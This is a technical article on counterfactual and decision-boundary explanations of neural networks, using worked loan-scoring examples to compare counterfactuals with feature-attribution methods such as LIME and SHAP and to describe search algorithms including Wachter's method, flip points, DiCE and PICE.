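# Counterfactual and decision-boundary explanations of neural networks

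## What a counterfactual explanation is and what it can reveal

A counterfactual explanation of a machine-learning model's decision is a changed version of the input that leads the same model to a different decision. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, a counterfactual is a similar application that the model would have accepted, and the difference between the two serves as the explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) named the idea and gave it its usual form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a borrower with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000.

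A counterfactual explanation describes how a model's output depends on its input, so people can understand it without knowing how the model works inside. A neural network can contain millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a list of them would mean nothing to a borrower and little to an engineer.

People use counterfactuals for two different purposes. A rejected borrower wants to know how to get the loan, while an auditor, regulator or developer wants to know whether the model responds to the same things a sensible judge would. The second use requires more concepts, starting with the boundary between decisions.

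### Scores and boundaries

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several classes, such as "approve" or "refuse". Most classifiers compute a score, or logit, for each class and choose the class with the highest score. With only two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the class. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (Black, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2021) describes deep networks in this way. The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which two classes tie for the highest score or, when there is only a single score, for which that score is zero.

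*Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020) calls the points on this boundary flip points. The closest flip point to a given input matters most because it gives the smallest change that alters the decision. *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019) notes that flip points exist for any classifier, not just neural networks.

Take a lender whose model uses two figures, income and outstanding debt, both in thousands of pounds:

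s = 0.10 × income − 0.20 × debt − 1

The model approves when s is above 0. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 15 scores 3 − 3 − 1 = −1, so the lender refuses. Raising the income to 40 with the same debt would bring the score to exactly 0, and so would lowering the debt to 10 with the same income. Both results are flip points, but neither is a counterfactual, because the model still refuses at 0. Any further rise in income or cut in debt would produce one. For example, a debt of 9.9 with the original income gives a score of 0.02 and an approval.

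### Choosing among many counterfactuals

Every application with a score above 0 is a possible counterfactual for this applicant, even one with an income of ten million, so researchers add requirements. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) sets out a rubric of desirable properties and grades published algorithms against it. Five properties matter here, though the terms for them still vary slightly between papers.

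A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the changed input the different decision, and otherwise it is a false statement about the model. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for counterfactual methods, measures validity as the share of attempts that reach the target.

Minimality means that the change is no larger than it has to be, under a stated measure of distance. Which change is smallest depends on the measure. In pounds, the applicant above needs a smaller change to debt alone (5) than to income alone (10). With straight-line distance, the closest flip point alters both figures, to an income of 32 and a debt of 11. Suppose instead that the lender divides each change by that figure's typical spread among applicants, which is 20 for income and 5 for debt. The rise in income then counts as half a unit and the cut in debt as one unit, so changing income is the shorter route.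 Wachter and colleagues offer a sensible default measure but let the choice depend on the case.

Sparsity means that few features change. It can pull against closeness: the point with income 32 and debt 11 is nearer in a straight line than either of the single-figure changes, yet it asks the reader to take in two changes at once. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes methods that shrink the set of altered features from methods that allow broader changes so long as the total shift stays small. (Some writers use "minimality" for the first of these, as *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) does.)

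Plausibility means that the changed input resembles inputs that occur in the world. If an applicant with an income of 5 changes only their debt, they reach the lender's boundary at a debt of −2.5, which no real applicant has. Researchers measure plausibility by comparing the counterfactual with the data. *CEL* fits a statistical model to the data and calculates how probable the counterfactual is under that model. *Fair Recourse for All* uses a network trained to reconstruct ordinary records from corrupted copies, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign that a record is unusual. Plausibility is hardest to achieve for images, where the smallest change that flips a decision is often invisible to people (an adversarial example).

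Actionability means that the counterfactual makes only changes that are feasible or allowed. *ACE* (2025) describes this as changing only mutable features, which rules out suggesting that someone become younger. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, reports that they usually measure actionability by specifying the constraints and counting the counterfactuals that satisfy all of them.

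### Two models that agree about the applicant

Now suppose that the lender had trained a different model:

s = 0.10 × income + 0.20 × debt − 7

Under the second model, the same applicant scores 3 + 3 − 7 = −1, so the score and the refusal are unchanged. Someone who saw only the score and the decision would have no reason to prefer one model to the other. But the second model reverses the sign on debt, so a larger debt leads to approval.

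| Income | Debt | Score, first model | Score, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 (the applicant) | −1 | −1 |
| 40 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| 30 | 20 | −2 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The counterfactual on debt shows this immediately. For the first model it is "with a debt just under 10, you would have had the loan", and for the second it is "with a debt just over 20, you would have had the loan". A lending officer could see that the second model is wrong without any training in statistics. A few hundred correct decisions might never expose the fault if most of the applicants in the test had similar debts.

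The table also shows that a counterfactual can be valid, minimal, sparse and plausible and still not reveal a model's fault. An income of 40 is a flip point for both models, so a counterfactual that changes only income is the same for the sound model and the faulty one. The distance measure determines whether a search returns this counterfactual or the one that changes debt. With the spreads of 20 and 5 assumed above, it would return the one that changes income.

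### Intuitive behaviour and three faults

The second model looks wrong because it doesn't behave as a person would expect. A model's behaviour is intuitive when its decision changes where a competent person would expect it to change and stays the same where that person would expect it to stay the same. Checking a model against this standard means looking for three kinds of fault.

A counterfactual can reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues give the toy example of a woman who trusts a man because he is a Capricorn. The counterfactual "if he were not a Capricorn, she would not trust him" accurately describes her belief, although star signs have no bearing on trustworthiness. In a more serious example, they use a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and the score on the law-school entrance exam (the LSAT).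 They trained it on data known to produce bias against black students, then computed what would have to change for each of five students to receive an average prediction. For the two black students, the counterfactuals changed race as well as the exam score. One of them would have needed to be white and to have an LSAT score of 33.5 instead of 28. The predictions already looked odd, since the network rated this student below a white student with lower earlier grades and a lower LSAT score, but the counterfactual shows directly that the prediction depends on race.

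That inference leans on minimality. A search that altered features freely might change a student's race for no reason. If the search pays a price for every change, a change of race appears only where it helps to reach the new prediction, and so Wachter and colleagues can conclude that the treatment of that student depends on race. (They add that dependence on race does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination, because a lender or a school may have a justification.)

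A model may also neglect something relevant. A third lender's rule, s = 0.10 × income − 4, ignores debt entirely. It also gives the applicant −1, and its boundary is at an income of 40. No counterfactual on debt exists for this model, and a standard search would return one on income without indicating that the model ignores debt. To find the neglect, the checker has to pick the feature that ought to matter, change it by a large amount and see that the decision stays the same. The result is a statement such as "even if you had no debt at all, the answer would still be no", which Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, call a semi-factual. The same kind of test works for features that ought not to matter, but there an unchanged decision is the desired result. Wachter and colleagues point out that an earlier fairness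 test, by Kusner and colleagues, changes a person's race or sex and requires the decision to remain the same.

The remaining fault is that a model responds to a feature in the wrong direction, as the second loan model does. Because the feature is relevant, a list of the features the model uses would not reveal this fault.

### What such a check leaves open

A counterfactual may be surprising because the person's expectations are wrong, even though the model is right. For instance, a model that favours applicants with a little debt would seem perverse, but it would be right if the lender's past customers with a modest loan and a clean payment record defaulted less often than those who had never borrowed. The counterfactual shows how the model behaves, but only data about borrowers can show whether that behaviour is a mistake. Intuitions about which inputs a model should use can also mislead.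 Wachter and colleagues cite work by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, who found that favouring features people thought were fair made a model less accurate and slightly more racially biased.

A counterfactual also tests a model's response near only one input. In the linear loan models, one well-chosen counterfactual is enough to show whether debt raises or lowers the score, because the direction is the same for every applicant. In a neural network, the direction can vary from one input to another. Black and colleagues prove that even in a network with a single hidden layer, a step away from one boundary can be a step towards another. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) warns that for image classifiers, a search for the nearest input that changes the classification may find a local quirk that reveals little about the classifier's broader behaviour. A faulty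 or sensible response near one applicant may therefore not be typical of the model. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, most methods in the literature are local in this sense.

A feature that a counterfactual leaves unchanged may still have mattered, because, as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual shows only some of the facts on which a decision depends. In the law-school example, the counterfactuals for the three white students changed only the exam score. An auditor who drew those three files would have seen no mention of race, although the network plainly used it. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better for studying systematic bias than explanations of single decisions. That seems right for measuring how common a fault is, but an auditor must first know which fault to count, and a single odd counterfactual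 can suggest one.

### Checking a model is different from offering recourse

Much of the literature on counterfactuals concerns recourse, meaning advice to a person on how to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. The calculation can be the same as when checking a model, but the standards for a good answer differ.

For the second loan model, "Borrow a little over £5,000 more" is accurate recourse, because an applicant who followed it would get the loan. For someone checking the model, the same explanation is a reason to withdraw it.

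Counterfactuals offered as recourse must be actionable, but requiring actionability can ruin an audit. Advising someone to change their race or age is cruel or useless, so recourse methods commonly hold such features fixed. If an auditor had done the same with the law-school network, the search could not have made the one change that exposed the problem.

Recourse also depends on cause and effect. A person who changes career to raise their income may also change other entries on the application, and so may not get the promised decision. The standard definition ignores these effects by changing some inputs and holding the rest constant, which Artelt and colleagues call a non-causal approach. This is usually acceptable for checking how a model responds to its inputs, although combinations of inputs that never occur are still implausible.

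A counterfactual can also go out of date, because someone who acts on it may come back months later to a retrained model. Black and colleagues compared networks that differed only in trivial ways, such as the random starting weights or a single training example, and found that counterfactuals from one network failed on another up to 94% of the time. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise by contract to honour a counterfactual for a fixed period. The problem is milder for an auditor, whose finding remains true of the model examined but needs to be checked again if the model is retrained.

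### Where the idea came from

Wachter and colleagues credit Martens and Provost with an earlier method for explaining a classifier by changing its input. It found words to remove from a web page so that the classifier would stop labelling it "adult", but it could not add words or adjust a quantity such as income. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues supplied a general definition of counterfactual explanations and a way to compute them by optimisation. They drew on philosophy, where one proposed condition on knowledge is that a person would not hold a belief if it were false. In their version, a fact explains a decision if the system would not have reached that decision if the fact had been different. They also borrowed the philosophical idea of the "closest possible world", which became the requirement that the change to the input be as small as possible.

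Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in response to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its binding articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but only a non-binding recital mentions an explanation of such decisions. On their reading, the GDPR therefore creates no enforceable right to have an individual decision explained. They proposed counterfactuals as explanations that companies could provide anyway, without disclosing trade secrets or trying to explain to the public how a network works.

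European law has since moved close to the 2017 proposal. The EU Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on an Austrian case, describes how a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court found that the GDPR gives such a person "a genuine right to an explanation", and that neither a formula nor a description of every step would satisfy it. For profiling of this kind, it added, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. The referring court had also complained that the company's information showed the customer to have very good credit standing, while its actual profiling had concluded the opposite. The EU court held that the explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied".

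## How counterfactuals differ from feature attribution

Feature attribution is the main alternative to counterfactuals for explaining a single decision. It gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the model's output, so a rejected loan applicant might learn that debt counted heavily against them and income only slightly. An attribution can expose faults that a counterfactual misses, but two models that follow different rules can have identical attributions.

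### What three attribution methods compute

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each input changes. For the first loan model above, s = 0.10 × income − 0.20 × debt − 1, the gradient is 0.10 for income and −0.20 for debt. An image classifier has a gradient for every pixel, and *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a way to turn these gradients into a picture, called a saliency map, with a single backward pass through the network. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the bright pixels as those the network is "looking at". Strictly, they are the pixels where a small change would most alter the score. (Concept activation vectors apply a similar idea to concepts that people can name, such as stripes.)

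*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a classifier's decision on one input by fitting a simple linear model around that input. For text, LIME deletes random sets of words from the document and runs the classifier on each altered copy. It then fits the linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original and using only a limited number of words. The explanation consists of the linear model's weights for those words. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels.

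Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them to machine learning under the name SHAP. The calculation starts from a baseline with none of the applicant's features, adds the features one at a time and records how far the output moves at each step. Because a feature's effect can depend on which others are already present, the calculation covers every possible order and takes the average. For a model with n features, the value for feature i is

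φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here S ranges over every set of features that excludes i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and f(S) is the output when only those features are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so SHAP usually estimates the average from a sample.

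In a linear model with independent features, the order in which features are added makes no difference, and each feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 35 and a debt of 10, and scores 0.5. For the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 15, income contributes 0.10 × (30 − 35) = −0.5 and debt contributes −0.20 × (15 − 10) = −1.0. These contributions add up to the drop from 0.5 to the applicant's score of −1.

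### Two rules with the same attributions

Suppose that a lender looks for two warning signs: a missed payment (A) and a loan elsewhere (B). The "or" model refuses anyone with A or B, while the "and" model refuses only people with both. Both models refuse an applicant who has both signs and approve the baseline applicant, who has neither. In the Shapley calculation below, a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0.

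| Order of adding | A, "or" model | B, "or" model | A, "and" model | B, "and" model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| B, then A | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the "or" model, whichever warning sign comes first causes the refusal and the second adds nothing. In the "and" model, the first adds nothing and the second causes the refusal. Averaging over the two orders hides this difference.

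The counterfactuals differ because the "or" model would grant the loan only if both warning signs were absent, while the "and" model would grant it if either were absent. If the lender's written policy were to refuse only people with both signs, the attributions would be the same whether or not the model followed it, but running the model again without the missed payment would show whether it did.

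The example simplifies one that Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han give in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020). They also produced the effect with real loans from Lending Club, a peer lending platform. They trained a model on the loans and simulated a lender that refused anyone whose predicted chance of default was above 23%. For one refused applicant, they considered only the loan amount and the income. Each had a Shapley value of 0.5 for the decision, and changing either to the average would have brought approval. When they lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, both had to change for the applicant to be approved, yet the Shapley values stayed at 0.5 each. Attributing the predicted chance of default instead of the decision would not have shown the difference either, because moving the threshold leaves the prediction unchanged.

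### Dividing an output and making a testable claim

An attribution divides the difference between two model outputs among the input features. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines the goal as scoring how much each feature contributes to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline, such as a black image. Integrated gradients, the method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input so that the contributions sum to exactly this difference.

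The baseline can change the explanation a great deal. If the average debt in the loan example were 15 instead of 10, the applicant's debt would have a Shapley value of 0, even though the applicant could still get the loan by cutting that debt to 9.9.

You can test the statement "with a debt of 9.9, you would have had the loan" by running the model once, but "debt contributed −1.0" doesn't predict the decision on any particular application. An auditor can check that a set of attributions has the right total, but many sets do. For the "or" model, 1 and 0 add up to the refusal just as well as 0.5 and 0.5. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the contributions must add up to the output, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature whose effect grows or stays the same must not lose credit. These conditions are reasons to prefer one division of credit over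 another, but running the model can't settle a dispute about them.

Counterfactuals also depend on choices, such as which values to reset features to. Fernández-Loría and colleagues found six counterfactuals for one refused loan when they reset features to the average for all applicants, but only one, concerning income, when they reset them to the values expected for similar approved applicants. Each counterfactual was still a true statement about the model.

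### What attributions show that a single counterfactual doesn't

An attribution covers every feature, which can make it better at exposing a fault. The second loan model above wrongly rewards debt, but a search that scaled each change by the feature's typical spread would return a counterfactual that changes only income, which would not show the fault. The Shapley values would show it. With the same average applicant as before, debt contributes +0.20 × (15 − 10) = +1.0, so the applicant's above-average debt counts in their favour. For the third lender, whose model ignores debt, this contribution would be 0.

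An attribution of zero is less conclusive when features interact. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a model with three features, one of which has a Shapley value of exactly 0. The features can be added in six orders, and adding this one pushes the decision one way in two of them, the opposite way in two, and has no effect in the other two. Removing it from the actual input still flips the decision, so an auditor would be wrong to take the 0 as proof that the model ignores the feature.

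LIME has also exposed a fault that accuracy figures did not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A counterfactual might have included "Posting" among a few deleted words, but a ranked list shows the reader such words directly.

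*Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) argues that a counterfactual alone is an incomplete explanation. In its example, a model gives a borrower a 0.75 probability of default. Telling him what salary would have secured the loan doesn't explain why he received that score, or whether his years of employment matter only when his salary is low. Counterfactuals and feature attributions may also help people with different tasks. In a 400-person experiment, *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) found that Shapley values helped people judge which features had counted against them, while counterfactuals helped them see what to change.

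Counting how often each feature changes across a set of counterfactuals also gives a ranking of features. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) compared such rankings with those from LIME and SHAP, and tested whether changing a highly ranked feature would alter the decision. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, a search that could change only one of the top three features found fewer than half of the counterfactuals requested, and often fewer than 30%. A search restricted to the other 17 found nearly all of them. The comparison is uneven, because changing 17 features offers many more ways to cross the boundary than changing one, and higher-ranked features generally did better than lower-ranked ones. Still, a feature can be important in LIME's or SHAP's sense without being enough, on its own, to change the decision.

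The choice of method mattered even more for a network that predicted hospital admissions from 222 features. The importance scores from LIME and SHAP were almost uncorrelated. LIME gave more weight to patients' complaints on arrival, whereas SHAP and the counterfactual ranking gave more to demographic features such as race and gender. Someone who looked only at LIME would have had little reason to investigate the model's fairness.

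### Deriving importance from the smallest change

In a linear model, the smallest change that alters the decision, measured by straight-line distance, is proportional to the weights. The first loan model has weights of 0.10 for income and −0.20 for debt, and the smallest change raises income by 2 and cuts debt by 4. *FIMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) uses this relationship to derive feature importance from counterfactuals. It trains one neural network to imitate the model and another to propose, for any input, a small change that flips the first network's decision.

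On a simple problem with two features, FIMAP's explanations pointed in nearly the same direction as LIME's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.936 (1 means identical directions). FIMAP took 53.5 seconds to train, then produced 2,000 explanations in about a hundredth of a second, while LIME took 214 seconds.

Categorical features are harder to handle, because someone has to decide how a change of race compares in size with a few extra years of age. In FIMAP, this comparison depends on two penalties that the researchers set. In one example, a model classed a man as a low earner, and FIMAP flipped the prediction by changing his race from black to white, adding 4.5 years to his age and adding 2.7 hours to his working week. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues conclude that the change of race was sufficient, but only another run with race changed alone could confirm this.

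### When the boundary curves

FIMAP recovers LIME-style importance only if the decision boundary is roughly flat near the input, or made of flat pieces. LIME has a similar weakness, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input.

If a model is linear, dividing the size of the score by the length of its gradient gives the exact distance to the boundary. For the loan applicant, this is 1 ÷ 0.224, or about 4.5, which is the distance to the closest flip point. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) tested this linear estimate on a small network that distinguished ships from planes. Very close to the boundary, the estimate was too short by a factor of about 2. Further away, it was sometimes too short by a factor of 20 or more.

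Following the gradient until the decision flipped worked much better. The distance to the boundary along this path averaged only 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point, although for 7% of the images the search left the range of legitimate images before it reached the boundary. But the gradient often pointed in a different direction from the closest flip point, and the angle between them tended to grow with distance. For an explanation, the direction matters more than the distance because it determines which features appear to be responsible. These results come from one small network and concern the slope at a single point, whereas LIME fits a line to a whole neighbourhood.

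White and d'Avila Garcez tested LIME more directly with their own method, CLEAR. It first runs the model repeatedly to find how far each feature must move, on its own, to flip the decision. It then estimates the same distances with a regression fitted to about 200 artificial cases, balanced between the classes. The gap between the estimated and actual change is the explanation's fidelity error. In one case, a network gave a patient a 0.69 probability of diabetes. CLEAR's regression estimated that the patient's scaled glucose reading would have to fall by 0.512 to reach the decision boundary. The actual figure was 0.557, an error of 0.045.

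Across five datasets, LIME's regressions estimated between 12% and 30% of these changes to within 0.25, compared with 39% to 80% for CLEAR. Conventional measures of fit barely reflected this problem. On credit-card data, LIME's regressions classified over 94% of cases correctly but estimated only 12% of the changes to within 0.25. Adding the known flipping points to CLEAR's regression raised its results to between 55% and 99.8%, but this version is partly tested on points used to fit it. White and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge the objection that LIME was not designed to estimate counterfactuals, but they consider the test fair because a satisfactory explanation should support such estimates.

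CLEAR's ability to fit curves and interactions does not fully explain its lead over LIME. When White and d'Avila Garcez removed the terms for these, CLEAR was still well ahead. They attribute part of LIME's poor result to its choice of cases, which did not isolate the region between the input and the boundary.

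## Computing counterfactuals for tabular data

Tabular data has one row per case and one column per feature, like a lender's file of applicants. A few lines of algebra are enough to find a counterfactual for the two-feature loan model. For a neural network with dozens of features, software has to search for one, and the search method affects which explanation people see and how much they can conclude from it.

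### Wachter's search

A program that can train a network can usually find counterfactuals for it too. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse: they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input until the output matches a target. Their search looks for the changed input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

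Here f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input, y′ is the target output, and d(x, x′) is the distance from the original input x. The weight λ sets how much the gap between f(x′) and y′ counts relative to distance.

To measure distance, they suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results. The MAD of debt is the median of the gaps between each applicant's debt and the median debt. For debts of 5, 8, 10, 15 and 40, the median is 10, the gaps are 5, 2, 0, 5 and 30, and the MAD is 5. If the largest debt were 400, the MAD would still be 5, but the standard deviation would be much larger.

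The search then goes as follows:

1. Start from a random x′ and a small λ.
2. Adjust x′ in small steps that reduce the total, until it stops falling.
3. Raise λ and repeat, until the output is close enough to the target.
4. Do all of this again from other random starting points and keep the best result.

The restarts are necessary because a search can settle in a local minimum, a point that is better than everything near it but not the best overall.

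The refused applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 15 scores −1 under the first loan model (s = 0.10 × income − 0.20 × debt − 1). With MADs equal to the spreads assumed earlier (20 for income and 5 for debt), reaching the boundary by raising income takes a smaller change relative to the MAD than lowering debt, so the search changes only income. If the target is 0 and the rise in income is a, the total is λ(0.10a − 1)² + a/20, which is smallest when a = 10 − 2.5/λ.

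| λ | Rise in income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 9.75 | −0.025 |
| 100 | 9.975 | −0.0025 |

The score gets closer to 0 but never reaches it, because stopping slightly short always makes the distance a little smaller. The model would therefore refuse all three of these applications. Setting the target past the boundary solves the problem. With a target of 0.1 and a λ of 10, the rise is 10.75 and the score is 0.075, so the model approves the application. Because a result can fall short of the boundary, a careful user runs the model on it before showing it to anyone.

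### How the choice of distance changes the explanation

We can instead measure straight-line distance, in thousands of pounds. If a is the rise in income and b is the cut in debt, the applicant reaches the boundary when 0.10a + 0.20b = 1. The shortest route to a straight boundary is perpendicular to it, which means changing the features in proportion to their weights, so b = 2a. Substituting this gives 0.5a = 1, so a = 2 and b = 4. The nearest boundary point has an income of 32 and a debt of 11.

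The table compares this point with the two single-feature changes. The last two columns use Wachter's distance with different MADs.

| Change | Straight line | MADs of 20 (income) and 5 (debt) | MADs of 10 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income +10 | 10 | **0.5** | 1 |
| Debt −5 | 5 | 1 | **0.5** |
| Income +2, debt −4 | **4.47** | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Each distance gives a different explanation for the same decision by the same model. The counterfactual is a higher income with MADs of 20 and 5, but a lower debt with MADs of 10 and 10. Wachter's distance leads to a single change here because, in a linear model, each feature requires a fixed distance per unit of change in the score, so achieving part of that change through a feature that requires more distance would increase the total.

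The choice of distance also matters to an auditor. The second loan model wrongly rewards debt. With MADs of 20 and 5, the search does not reveal this fault, but with MADs of 10 and 10 it returns "borrow 5 more", which makes the fault obvious. Running the search with several distances is an easy precaution.

Wachter and colleagues show the same effect in their law-school network. With plain squared distance, the search tended to change students' earlier grade averages, because grades span a much smaller range than exam scores. One student would have needed a grade average of 8.4 and another an average of −1.6. Dividing by each feature's spread kept the grades at sensible values, and the MAD-weighted distance left the students' original grades unchanged.

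Their search also proposed impossible values for race, such as 0.3 and −1.0, although the data records race only as 0 or 1. They fixed this by running the search twice, once with race held at each value, and keeping the closer result. That works for one binary feature, but ten such features would need 1,024 runs.

### Flip points and the homotopy method

Wachter's objective trades accuracy against distance. In *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary instead make the boundary a strict condition. For a network with two classes, they look for the point x̂ that solves

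minimise ‖x̂ − x‖ subject to z₁(x̂) = ½

where z₁ is the network's output for the first class and the two outputs add up to 1. With more classes, the two classes of interest must tie and all the others must score lower. An input to a ten-class network therefore has nine closest flip points, one for each alternative class.

This problem can be hard to solve directly because a network's output may barely change across large areas, which gives the search no direction to follow, and change very steeply elsewhere. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary recommend a homotopy method, which solves an easy version of the problem and gradually turns it into the real one. They first alter the constants in the network's last layer so that the original input is itself a flip point, and rescale the network's internal functions so that the gradients are neither tiny nor huge. They then restore the original network in up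 to ten steps. At each step, they search for the closest flip point, starting from the previous one.

The loan model shows how this works, although it is simple enough not to need it. Changing the constant from −1 to 0 gives the applicant a score of exactly 0, so the search begins on the boundary. Lowering the constant back in four equal steps moves the closest flip point as follows:

| Constant | Income | Debt |
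|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 15 |
| −0.25 | 30.5 | 14 |
| −0.50 | 31 | 13 |
| −0.75 | 31.5 | 12 |
| −1 | 32 | 11 |

Each answer is close to the previous one. In a network, the path these answers follow can bend and may still lead to a local minimum, so Yousefzadeh and O'Leary don't claim that their flip points are always the closest. The method is fast enough for routine use. On a 2017 laptop, computing a flip point took about five seconds for a census dataset with both numerical and categorical features, and under a second for datasets with only numerical features.

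### Sets of counterfactuals, fixed features and intervals

Showing several counterfactuals reduces the dependence on one distance measure. Wachter and colleagues suggest keeping the different local minima that their random restarts find. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), a method and software package that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), searches for a varied set directly. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) gives the quantity that DiCE minimises for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ:

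(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

The first term penalises counterfactuals that miss the desired outcome y, the second penalises distance from the original input, and the third rewards variety.

The diversity term is the determinant of a table of similarities between the counterfactuals. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) uses a common measure of similarity, 1 ÷ (1 + distance). For two counterfactuals with similarity k₁₂, the determinant is 1 − k₁₂², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. Suppose DiCE compares two ways for the applicant to get the loan: an income of 41 or a debt of 9.5. When income is divided by its spread of 20 and debt by its spread of 5, the straight-line distance between these counterfactuals is 1.23, and their diversity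 is 0.80. Incomes of 41 and 42 are 0.05 apart and have a diversity of 0.09, so DiCE would favour the first pair.

For the faulty loan model, a pair like this would include a counterfactual that raises debt, which would reveal the fault even with MADs of 20 and 5. But with 50 features and four counterfactuals, even a varied set may not change the one feature that the model treats wrongly.

Users can also hold chosen features fixed or force them to change. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggest finding the closest flip point for a person of a different gender or race and comparing it with the closest one for a person of the same gender or race.

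An interval counterfactual gives a range of values instead of a single point, such as "with an income of at least 37 and a debt of no more than 13, you would have had the loan". An algorithm can build one by starting from a valid counterfactual and widening each feature's range for as long as every combination inside the ranges gets the new decision. In a linear model, it only needs to check the worst combination. Here that is an income of 37 with a debt of 13, which scores 3.7 − 2.6 − 1 = 0.1, so every other combination in the ranges is also approved. The ranges depend on one another, so allowing debts of up to 15 would raise the minimum income above 40.

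In a neural network, the worst combination may lie somewhere in the middle of the ranges. Testing a random sample of points can find exceptions but can't rule them out. Guaranteeing that there are none requires knowing how the network divides up the inputs.

### Linear pieces and provably nearest counterfactuals

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so for any given input it is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the whole network behaves as a linear model. Each pattern of on and off units therefore corresponds to a flat-sided region of inputs with its own linear model.

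A network with a single ReLU is enough to show why this matters:

s = 0.10 × income − 0.20 × max(0, debt − 12) − 3.4

When debt is above 12, this simplifies to the first loan model. When debt is below 12, the unit is off and debt has no effect, so the boundary is at an income of 34. The usual applicant, with an income of 30 and a debt of 15, scores −1, and the gradient there points towards an income of 32 and a debt of 11. But that point is below the debt threshold of 12 and scores −0.2, so the model would refuse it. The nearest boundary point is where the two pieces of the boundary meet, at an income of 34 and a debt of 12, a distance of 5 from the applicant.

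*PICE* (Villani, Albini and colleagues, 2024) turns this into an algorithm that always finds the nearest counterfactual in straight-line distance, if one exists. The algorithm lists all the linear pieces, cuts each one wherever the decision boundary crosses it, and keeps the parts with the desired decision. It returns the point in those parts that is closest to the input. Because the search covers every piece, it can't get stuck in a local minimum.

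The difficulty is the number of pieces. The networks in the main experiments had three layers of seven units, which gives about two million on–off patterns. Most of these patterns are impossible, and PICE saves time by ruling them out in groups. For example, if no input can turn the first unit off and the next two on, PICE skips every pattern that begins that way.

On a census dataset, PICE's counterfactuals were 0.064 from the original input on average, compared with 0.687 for Wachter's method. These distances treat categories such as occupation as continuous quantities. With a distance that counts any change of category as a full unit, the averages were 6.76 for PICE and 7.01 for Wachter's method. The value of proving that a counterfactual is nearest therefore depends on the distance used. PICE was much slower, taking about 64 seconds compared with 0.28 seconds for Wachter's method.

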